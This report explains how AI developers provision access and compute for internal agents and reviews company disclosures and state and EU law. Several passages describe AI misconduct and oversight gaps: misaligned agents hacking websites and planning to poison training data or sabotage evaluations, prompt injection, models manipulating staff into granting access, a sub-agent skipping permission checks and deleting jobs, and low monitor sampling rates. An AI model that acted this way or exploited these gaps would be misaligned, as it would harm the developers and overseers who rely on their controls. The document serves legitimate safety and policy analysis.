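# How AI developers give their own models access and compute as internal agents

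## Internal agents and the basic terms of access control

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a request to another system. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. An internal agent is one that its developer runs inside the company. OpenAI's engineers use Codex, the company's coding agent, on OpenAI's own code, and Anthropic's engineers use Claude on theirs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes internal deployment from development because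 an internally deployed system already does useful work. The developer may also sell the underlying model to the public, but not the tools and access that surround it internally.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own reports that about 30,000 of these agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, and that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Each agent needs provisioning, which means that a person or an automatic process gives it an identity, keys, permissions, a place to run and computing power, and later takes them back.

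### One task from start to finish

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives an example of a request from a team at OpenAI to make sure a service starts in under 800 milliseconds. An engineer can type this request and then leave. Single runs on that team regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, extracts commands from that text, runs them and returns the results to the model. Access therefore depends on the running program and the keys it can use, so it stays the same if the company swaps in a more capable model.

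The agent begins by reading the repository, which holds a project's code and its history. The server that hosts the repository has to determine who is making the request (authentication) and what the requester may access (authorisation). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. It uses "authorisation" both for the access privileges of a user, program or process and for the act of granting them. Both definitions cover software as well as people, so the terms apply to agents with little adjustment.

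An agent authenticates by presenting a credential. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines the word strictly, and with human account holders in mind, as a record that ties an identity to something its holder controls. Engineers use it more loosely for the key, token or certificate itself. A common kind, the bearer token, works for anyone who has it, and the server receives the same token whether the engineer, the agent or a thief sends it.

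The credential may belong to a service account, which Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes as an account for an application or a computing workload rather than a person. Or the agent may have delegated access, which means it works on the engineer's behalf and can do no more than the engineer is allowed to do. A program that logs in as a service account gets access to every resource the account may use. An agent that uses the nightly build's account, for example, might gain the right to publish releases along with the right to read code. Reading this one repository takes a single permission, a rule that allows an identity to perform a given action on a given resource. Security writers often use "privilege" to mean much the same thing; NIST's *privilege* entry defines it as a right that gives its holder access to an otherwise restricted object, state or resource.

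Next the agent checks how long the service takes to start. On Lopopolo's team, it directly queries logs and metrics in a monitoring system that exists only for that copy of the code and disappears when the task is complete. At a company where the agent reads a shared dashboard, the same check may require access to a system that also shows other teams' services, customer traffic or the progress of a training run.

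Then the agent, which has only been reading so far, tries a fix and launches a test job. The job needs a machine, processor time and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can touch. OpenAI (2026) describes two sandbox modes that it allows when running Codex internally. One lets the agent only read, and the other also lets it write in its workspace. If the test has to download a software package, the grant must also cover egress, which is network traffic that leaves the environment. OpenAI's policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A test job can also run under its own identity, which is easy to overlook. If the test cluster's account can read a database that the agent cannot, the agent can write a test that reads it.

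Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its edits into the main code. Writing to a side branch and merging into the main one are separate permissions, so a company can let agents write but let only people merge. Lopopolo's team lets agents merge too, and they often merge their own pull requests. People may review these but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. The team began with three engineers, and about 1,500 pull requests went through in five months. Lopopolo defends the light checks on the ground that corrections there take little effort and waiting holds up work. That is a reasonable trade-off for an internal beta of a software product. But it weakens separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive action so that no single identity can complete it alone, and it looks much worse in a repository that holds the code for monitoring agents.

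Once the change is complete, the agent no longer needs any of this access. Standing privilege is access that stays in force whether or not a task is using it. Ad hoc access is access that somebody granted outside the normal process, or that remains after the reason for it has ended. An example is a token that someone pasted into a settings file to get one stuck job through and that is still there months later.

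### What an agent can do and what it may do

OpenAI's documentation for Codex distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, make a more general distinction in a "playbook" for preventing loss of control over AI systems. They call the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world its affordances, and the authorisations to use them its permissions. For example, an agent may have the technical means to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish. An agent that has permission to publish but cannot reach the site is unable to use that permission until someone provides a way to reach it.

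When an agent is able to do something it isn't permitted to do, the gap is dangerous if nothing enforces the restriction. For example, an engineer might instruct an agent not to touch the training cluster but leave it with a token that works there, so the agent could still use the cluster. Rules about commands can leave a similar gap. OpenAI lets Codex run certain commands that inspect its computing clusters without stopping for approval. That rule determines what the agent may run without asking, but a separate setting on a separate system determines what the cluster will accept from the credential behind the command. Anyone checking the agent's access has to look at both.

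An agent's reach is therefore everything it is able to read, change or start with the access it holds. Listing its permissions is not enough to measure this, because one permission can let the agent use another system's permissions, as with the test job that had its own database access. Kwon and Casper describe the extreme case of a system that can call other AI systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs that change how later systems behave. They argue that no single checkpoint, whether an input filter, an output review or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk.

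The standard remedy is *least privilege*, which NIST defines as limiting users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. Security teams usually add a time limit, so that access ends when the task does. Excess access is then anything the agent can reach but doesn't need for its task.

That subtraction is hard to carry out for an agent. Until the agent has looked, nobody knows whether the slow start comes from the service, a library it loads or a database it waits for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege when the actions an agent will require are not fully predictable at deployment. One possible answer, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among its open research problems, is to grant each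 permission when a step requires it and revoke it immediately afterwards. This suits a single bug fix better than a job that recurs every morning, where the repeated granting becomes a nuisance that is easiest to avoid by leaving the access on.

### How internal use differs from a public product

Customers also run coding agents, and the terms introduced so far apply equally to those agents. According to Kwon and Casper, internal use differs from customer use in system configuration, access patterns and applications.

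Internal and public versions of a model differ partly in their safeguards. A public model is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage restrictions. Inside the company, developers often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because these are more useful for research. Developers accept the added risk on the grounds that they control the environment and the users are employees. They can also give the internal system abilities that no customer's chatbot has, such as running code on company servers.

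Customers use a model through a metered and logged interface with narrow rights, whereas some employees can change the instructions it receives before every task, its behavioural guidelines or the tools connected to it. An employee could give the model a harmful goal deliberately, or accidentally through a badly written prompt. Internal agents may also call other agents with little human oversight.

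The applications of a public product are kept separate from the company's own data and infrastructure, whereas an internal system might analyse detailed records of user behaviour, or design experiments and write code for the next model. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) set out a similar scheme earlier, with lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application as its layers. Both works describe what internal systems can have, but neither is based on an inspection of a company's systems. OpenAI's sandbox and network rules for Codex are evidence that internal use is not necessarily unrestricted.

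Some assets can be reached only from inside the company. Unreleased code is the clearest example, since an internal agent may read the company's private codebase and write to its experimental code. An agent that can launch or alter a training run uses the company's scarcest computers and may shape a future model. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, matter because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or logs. The code of the safeguards is also internal, including the monitors that watch agents and the evaluations that test new models. Pistillo and colleagues describe how an agent with hostile aims could use this access to poison training data or a reward model (the component that scores a model's answers during training), so that a successor inherits the same aims, and to sabotage the evaluations that would have revealed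 the problem.

A public product also has a release date, which gives people a reason to check it beforehand. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, gaining uses and permissions along the way, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

### Three causes of harm

Excess access causes damage only when something goes wrong. The agent may misread the request, or make a small error early on and build forty more steps on it. Stix and colleagues cite a stranger failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3, older OpenAI models that answered a question about one very rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". They call such cases pure malfunctions because no wrong goal causes them.

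An agent may also follow instructions planted by an attacker. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. This is called indirect prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email that directs the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. Agents that deal with the public are more exposed than agents inside a company, but an internal coding agent is also exposed when it downloads a package or reads an outside bug report. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, the planted instruction can affect later tasks long after its source has gone.

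The agent may also pursue something its operators did not ask for, which is what Stix and colleagues mean by misalignment. The Forum's phrase "misaligned agent actions" is broader and also covers errors and injections. Pistillo and colleagues report a series of real incidents in 2026, all originating in internal deployment, and write that misaligned agents have attempted to hack government websites and outside companies. Their report, a call to action for policymakers, also forecasts that misalignment will compound from one model generation to the next. Developers cannot count on finding a misaligned agent beforehand, because standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

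Suppose the agent fixing the slow service also has a leftover token with write access to the storage where another team keeps its model weights. A mistaken agent could delete the wrong directory while cleaning up after its test. An agent manipulated by a malicious package could overwrite the weights with a file the attacker chose, and a misaligned agent might replace them for its own ends. Without the token, all of these attempts would fail at the same authorisation check, so nobody would have to predict which kind of failure will occur. The Forum says that an injection attack that achieves little against an agent in a tight sandbox could lead to stolen data or unauthorised system changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. The security term "insider threat", which means harm through legitimate access, likewise covers both deliberate and accidental harm.

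An agent with less access can do less, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen access over time. Narrow access also protects less well against an agent that tries to get around it. They warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed people into granting more. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five partner agencies that addresses privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than anyone meant it to have. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can easily raise its own privileges, so whoever grants that access has to assume the agent can already reach everything the new credentials could open.

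## What the developers disclose about their agents' access

Most of what outsiders know about internal agents' access comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of their offline monitoring, in which automatic monitors and then people review records of what an agent has already done. GovAI researchers knew of no other developer that had done so when they wrote *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. The published accounts give some detail about how much the agents do and how the companies monitor them, but less about what a particular agent can access.

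### How widely the companies use their agents

Anthropic has given several figures for the share of its code that Claude writes, and they don't all measure the same thing. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* gave the June figure as more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's August Risk Report put it at "a large majority" of the code merged into production codebases, and by November it was above 90% of merged code. Generated code includes drafts that nobody merges, and production code is only part of what a company writes, so these figures don't show that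 the share fell and then recovered.

None of these figures, including OpenAI's 5.7 workdays of agent effort per human workday, measures access. An agent confined to side branches of one repository could write nearly all of the merged code if people approved its changes, and an agent that writes no code could hold a token for the training cluster. The figures do show how much work would stop if a company suddenly cut its agents' access, which is one reason to expect that access to last.

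Staff usually get a new model before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a more recent example. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available to its staff on February 24, 2026, and announced the model publicly six weeks later. A 24-hour review before the internal launch included checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test to hide an ability.

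In August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release a model it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but SiliconANGLE reported that the company's staff used it heavily. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests. There may be good reasons for that, since many of those tests concern what outsiders might do with a public product, but heavy internal use is also a kind of deployment.

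Anthropic also surveys its staff on their use of the models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, recommends in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that these surveys use a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It raises no objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence it had.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February 2026, is the first of a series that the company expects to publish every three to six months. It covers all of the company's models, including any that it runs only internally. Staff were using Claude Opus 4.6, then the main internal model, across research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards. Some of this work had no human operator. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model gives an identical description of how the model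 was used.

This broad list includes work on security and safeguards, which gives an agent access to the systems meant to catch a misbehaving model. It is unclear from the description whether Opus 4.6 could change those systems or only read them, the difference that matters most for its reach.

Both documents assess the risk of sabotage, in which a model with powerful access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The February Risk Report also covers three other kinds of catastrophic risk, but sabotage depends most directly on an agent's access. The company considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people always review and rework their output, but "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out major technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do. Opus 4.6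 fell between these two cases. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but it was reliable only on a smaller set of simpler ones.

Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". Most of the argument for that rating concerns the model rather than its access. Anthropic argues that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that its tests found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It then argues that, with its security and monitoring safeguards in place, the model could not reason secretly or carry out long plans well enough to do serious harm. The company acknowledges that it cannot rely on experience with earlier models for every future one, because that argument requires having deployed a similar and not much weaker model without warning signs. Safeguards, and what the agents can access, therefore matter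 more with each new generation.

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers events up to July 15, 2026. It raised the rating to "low" and gives much more detail on monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes two automatic monitors. One reads only what the model produces. It checks all output in which the model reasons at length in a common agent harness, and 5% of other such output that shows signs of tool use. The other, which is newer, also reads the prompt. It covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use and, inconsistently, 0.02% of everything else. After a second stage removes false alarms, researchers manually review about 50 agent runs a week.

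Monitoring coverage depends heavily on the software that runs the agent. An engineer who launches an agent from a homemade script may move it from a category where every call is checked to one where only one call in 500 is. Under this scheme, ad hoc set-ups are likely to get less review than standard ones, though they deserve more because nobody designed their access.

The August report describes one such incident. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and the monitors did not cover the sub-agents either. One sub-agent deleted many jobs. ai.rud.is points out that the deletion, not a monitor, revealed the problem. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record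 to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping permission checks.

Records are of little help if nobody reviews them. thezvi points to an evaluation at Anthropic in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past runs. This is a fair reason to doubt that the company would quickly notice an ordinary agent with more network access than intended, although the models were in a test environment and not doing office work.

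Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider coverage than the August report does. The company says it has expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls would address the cause of the job deletion more directly than offline monitoring, which works after the fact and would have recorded the deletion without preventing it.

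### What OpenAI has published

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company uses the monitoring system across its standard internal deployments. After a session ends, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking checks the agent's tool use and internal reasoning for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It sends suspicious cases to people.

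*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news article, reports that the monitoring covers tens of millions of interactions. It calls the monitoring "real-time", which is hard to reconcile with a review that starts after the session. A later review can limit repeated harm, but it does not restrict what the agent can reach the first time. If an agent copies a file it should not have, the copying will be finished before the review begins.

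The word "standard" also leaves unclear how many of OpenAI's agents run outside its standard arrangement. This matters because the trouble at Anthropic came from an agent outside Anthropic's standard arrangement.

The clearest disclosures about what agents can reach concern Codex. OpenAI has published the sandbox modes and network rules for its internal use of Codex, which limit the files and network destinations the agent can access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. To debug a training run, an agent must at least be able to read information about it. Restarting the run or changing its settings would require separate permission, and it is unclear from the statement whether Codex had it.

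OpenAI has gone further than monitoring at least once, when it paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the pause in detail, but rejected monitoring as a lasting answer for models that get around restrictions whenever doing so helps them finish a task. That objection is strong when the agent has broad access, because the monitor then has to catch every serious attempt, and weaker when the agent lacks the credentials to succeed.

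Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough for an outsider to tell how well its monitoring works. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial records of attacks, but not how many of those records pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every case that employees flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious cases, a monitor that catches only obvious cases would get the same result.

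### Google, Meta and the other developers

Google and Meta have shown METR, an outside evaluator, more than they have told the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, including details of internal use, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge. This finding covers the companies as a group, so the public can't tell from it what each company's agents could access.

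Google DeepMind and Meta both address internal use in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives examples of protections for important internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control, as Delaney and colleagues note. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines internal deployment as covering models available exclusively to Meta's personnel, according to Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Under that definition, a public model would not count even if Meta's engineers ran it with access to private code. Charnock and colleagues deliberately count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as training, evaluation or maintaining infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. Their definition is better for questions of access, because what a model can reach depends on the tools and credentials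 it is given.

xAI, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not take part in the four-company assessment. One public statement about xAI's model Grok does concern its reach. Elon Musk wrote that Grok would read every post and watch every video on the social network X, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content, as Kwon and Casper report. This describes very broad read access to user data, but gives no indication of what limits or approvals would apply.

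### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table lists the main disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI. "Not disclosed" means the company withheld that information from its public report. A dash means only that there is no entry. Other developers may also have published disclosures, but the table doesn't cover them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | August 2026, ai.rud.is: privileged cloud identities must re-authenticate every hour. This is a general control and not specific to agents. | – |
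| **Repositories** | August 2026, The Next Web: Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into production codebases. | 2026, Lopopolo: on one product team, agents read, write and merge code. |
| **Data** | February 2026, Anthropic: staff use Opus 4.6 for data generation. | 2026, Lopopolo: agents query logs and metrics for their own copy of the code. OpenAI also has an internal data agent. |
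| **Compute** | February 2026, Anthropic: uses include model training. August 2026, ai.rud.is: an agent could delete jobs on a sensitive cluster. | 2026, Charnock and colleagues: Codex helped monitor and debug a training run. 2026, Codex policy: it may run some cluster inspection commands without approval. |
| **Network** | August 2026, ai.rud.is: egress limits and network segmentation help protect model weights. Caveats on six of ten weight-security controls: not disclosed. | 2026, Codex policy: expected destinations are open, some others are closed, and unfamiliar ones need approval. |
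| **Approvals** | August 2026, ai.rud.is: access to model weights needs approval from two parties. New controls block the skipping of permission checks. | 2026, Codex policy: the agent must stop and ask before some actions. |
| **Logging** | August 2026, ai.rud.is: monitors cover between 0.02% and 100% of traffic, depending on its type, and miss some employees and sensitive cluster use. Simple ways to disable monitoring: not disclosed. | March 2026, IT Brief UK: a model reviews sessions after they end, across standard internal deployments. |

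The table can't show whether one company gives its agents less access than the other, because the entries differ in scope and detail. Many of Anthropic's come from a company-wide risk assessment, and several describe controls on the whole company. OpenAI's rules for Codex cover one product in more detail, and Lopopolo describes a single team.

### What the law makes companies report

California and New York both have laws that cover developers' internal use of their models. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Delaney and colleagues describe the relevant texts as substantially identical. Covered developers must publish a framework, redacted where necessary, that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic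 risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their protections when deciding to use a model "extensively" internally.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

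These duties cover internal agents, but not in much detail. Kwon and Casper note that, as of January 2026, neither law defined "extensively" or specified which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. An agent could gain access to a new cluster the day after a quarterly summary, and the state might not learn of it for three months. The summaries are confidential and don't include the underlying evaluation data, and no independent body verifies them. New York requires developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours. California doesn't require registration, but it protects covered employees who blow the whistle, which matters because employees are often the only people who know what an agent can access.

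A summary can meet these requirements without listing any credentials or permissions. It has to address catastrophic risk, and a company could reasonably conclude that most excess access is far less serious, so the summary is unlikely to mention the leftover token in an engineer's settings file.

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers purely internal use. The argument that it does starts from Article 2(1), which applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service, to organisations that use such systems from within the EU, and to systems whose output is used there. Kwon and Casper note that a provider can put a system into service for its "own use", which fits an internal agent well.

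The argument that the Act does not cover internal agents rests on two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a company puts a system into service or on the market. A developer could argue that an agent that helps build the next model is a research tool. That argument depends largely on whether research is the agent's sole purpose. An agent that only runs experiments has a much stronger claim to the exemption than one that also fixes the company's payment system, and many coding agents do whatever work comes up. Kwon and Casper read the research exemption as narrow. If they are right, a general-purpose internal agent would usually fall under the Act.

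Even then, the company may not have to produce the most detailed report. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act, asks them to describe their security protections and how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models. It also requires them to guard against a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging the company's work. But Kwon and Casper explain that the detailed report is due when the company places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is the company's general safety and security framework. A model like Model 2 could therefore do a great deal of work without needing its own report.

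### What an internal-use report should contain

Because the laws leave so much open, Delaney and colleagues propose a single format that would satisfy all three. It covers two sources of danger, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses a model. For each, the company should give evidence on means (whether the model or person could cause harm), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether they could get the chance to do so unnoticed).

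An agent's access comes under opportunity, where the company should report its internal use cases and the permissions that go with them, its monitoring, its security tests and its control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards would hold against a model that tried to defeat them. Delaney and colleagues think arguments about means are the most likely to weaken over time, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when a company regularly tests its own controls by attacking them. The researchers expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model embedded throughout a company will have the ability and the opportunity to do harm.

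That last point is plausible, but it doesn't justify putting less work into access now, because a company can check in a few seconds whether a token works, while researchers still struggle to establish a model's motives.

Under the guide, a company should also assess whether an internal system poses more risk than anything it has released. If it does, and the means, motive or opportunity for harm have grown since the last report, the company should write a new safety argument. It should do so within 14 days if the change seriously undermines the old argument. Other changes go in a quarterly report.

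This scheme covers new models better than new permissions. Delaney and colleagues list three changes that would bring a system into scope: greater capability, weaker safeguards, and a new kind of training that makes bad goals harder to rule out. They don't list wider access, even though their definition of internal use includes public models with expanded access. They also say that adding a single new tool does not by itself bring a system into scope, but for an agent, one new tool can matter more than a new model, for instance if the tool manages credentials. They do recognise that small changes add up and may eventually require a new assessment. A simple improvement would be to bring a system into scope whenever it gains any new access to training clusters, model weights or monitoring code.

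Charnock and colleagues ask companies to disclose some facts that bear more directly on access: how long their agents usually run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees can use internal models. They also want companies to list prohibited uses, such as deploying code to production autonomously, working with customer data unsupervised and gaining access to clusters of AI chips. Such a list is easy to publish, but readers would still need to know which prohibitions the company enforces with technical controls.

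### The arguments for withholding and for disclosure

Anthropic says it redacts parts of its reports because they would increase the risk of misuse or because they would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It applied the same test to its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview. It shows the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team, its technical employees more broadly and some outside reviewers, and asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

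The security argument is strongest for specific weaknesses. Anthropic's monitoring could be turned off in simple ways, which the company left out of the public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to ai.rud.is. Companies usually hide such details from human attackers, but a future model trained on a public report could also learn how to avoid its own monitoring. Delaney and colleagues likewise advise companies to consider what a misbehaving AI system might read. Redacting the public version is only a partial defence, because an internal agent with access delegated by an employee who can read the full text may be able to read it too.

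Delaney and colleagues would also keep most information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because details of access controls and staff vetting could help a malicious employee. They consider reporting on the models' own misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary. But the two overlap when an agent works through an engineer's account. The agent is then subject to the engineer's access controls, so a full description of its permissions would reveal part of what the annex is meant to protect.

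Disclosure could also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details about computing power could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and that visibly shifting more of it to internal research could push rivals to do the same. They suggest that companies publish normalised figures or high-level summaries, delay some disclosures, and give the rest to regulators or to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. They also discuss the risk of bad publicity, for example if a company admits that its agents run with little oversight. Summaries cannot remove that risk entirely, and they should not, because one purpose of disclosure is to raise public concern about dangerous practices.

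The practical argument for openness is that outsiders find faults. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. By August, Anthropic had patched some of them. This is good evidence for giving outside reviewers access, but weaker evidence for publication, because Rein worked with the company's permission and the public never needed to see the details.

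Kwon and Casper argue more broadly for disclosure. Outsiders can learn about a public product from user complaints, press coverage and independent research, but they see no such evidence about an internal agent. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. Internal use also shapes the products later released to the public, so people outside the company have a stake in it.

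Companies could disclose much of what outsiders need to know without giving attackers much help. They could say whether their agents have their own accounts, who approves the agents' access to a training cluster, and what share of agents run without logs. In its August report, Anthropic published figures on its monitoring but withheld the ways around it. Publishing sampling rates still carries some risk, because a model that learned them would know which kinds of traffic the monitors rarely check. Raising the low rates is a better remedy than keeping them secret, and publishing them adds pressure to do so.

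When a company withholds information, Delaney and colleagues want it to explain why, because otherwise a reader cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. The August report falls short of this on weight security. It lists ten controls and redacts the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A reader who wants to know whether two-party approval protects the weights cannot tell whether that control has a caveat.

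## Choosing the identity and credentials an agent uses

When the agent that is fixing the slow service asks for the repository, the server has to attribute the request to an account. The company can let the agent use an employee's login, give it a service account that it shares with other programs, or create a separate identity for it and link that identity to a responsible person. This choice largely determines how much the agent can access before anyone writes a rule for it, and what an investigator later finds in the logs.

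### Three ways to identify an agent

Letting the agent use an employee's login is the easiest option to arrange. An engineer starts the agent on a laptop, where it runs under the engineer's account and can use the same files, saved sessions and keys. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, calls this model common and convenient but warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user and act with broad access. An engineer who has been at a company for five years probably has access to many systems that the agent doesn't need for its task. The company also struggles to keep a central list of its agents, because each one appears only as activity on somebody's laptop.

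A shared service account suits work done when no employee is present, such as a nightly job. The job keeps running if the engineer who set it up leaves, and the logs at least show that a program was acting. But if ten agents share the account, it must have every permission that any of them needs, so each agent gets the access of all ten. The quickest way to connect an agent is often a static API key, a long string that the program sends with each request. NIST notes that such a key gives broad access to the service behind it and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

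When an agent has its own identity, NIST recommends giving it a separate identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the user or system that operates it. Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA and its partner agencies also advise a distinct identity for every agent. Surace, a commentator quoted there, wants every agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do.

A person linked to an agent may be lending it their access or may be responsible for it as its owner. An agent that investigates a bug for an engineer should have access delegated by that engineer. An agent that runs every night acts on its own behalf, and its owner is responsible for it without lending it any access. If the owner leaves the company, someone else has to take over that responsibility.

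| | Employee's login | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Everything the employee can reach | Everything that any program on the account needs | What the company grants that agent and, for delegated work, no more than the person may do |
| **Tracing an action** | Logs show the employee, whoever acted | Logs show the account, but not which agent acted or who gave it the task | Logs can show both the agent and the person |
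| **Withdrawing access** | Blocking the login also locks out the employee | Blocking the account stops every program that uses it | The company can disable one agent |

The last row matters most in an emergency. If an agent on a shared account starts deleting files, the engineer on call must either let it continue or also stop nine other jobs, one of which may be the backup.

Giving an agent its own identity is the best choice for anything beyond a quick experiment, but the advantages aren't automatic, because a company can still make the agent's account an administrator. The company also has to create, record and remove every identity, and if it has 30,000 agents running at once, it has to automate that work.

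An agent with its own identity can also end up using a person's. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask its user for more input. NIST notes that an agent can use this feature to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but users can still enter a password if asked.

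### A delegated request, step by step

Suppose the engineer asks the agent why the service starts slowly, and the agent needs to read logs in a shared monitoring system. The engineer first logs in to the company's identity provider, the system that checks who employees are, and receives an identifying token.

The agent's program then has to prove its own identity. It could send a stored password, but somebody would have to store it first, and anyone who found it could use it. With *workload identity*, the program doesn't need a stored password because the identity system recognises the workload (the running program) by facts that its machine and operating system can confirm. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

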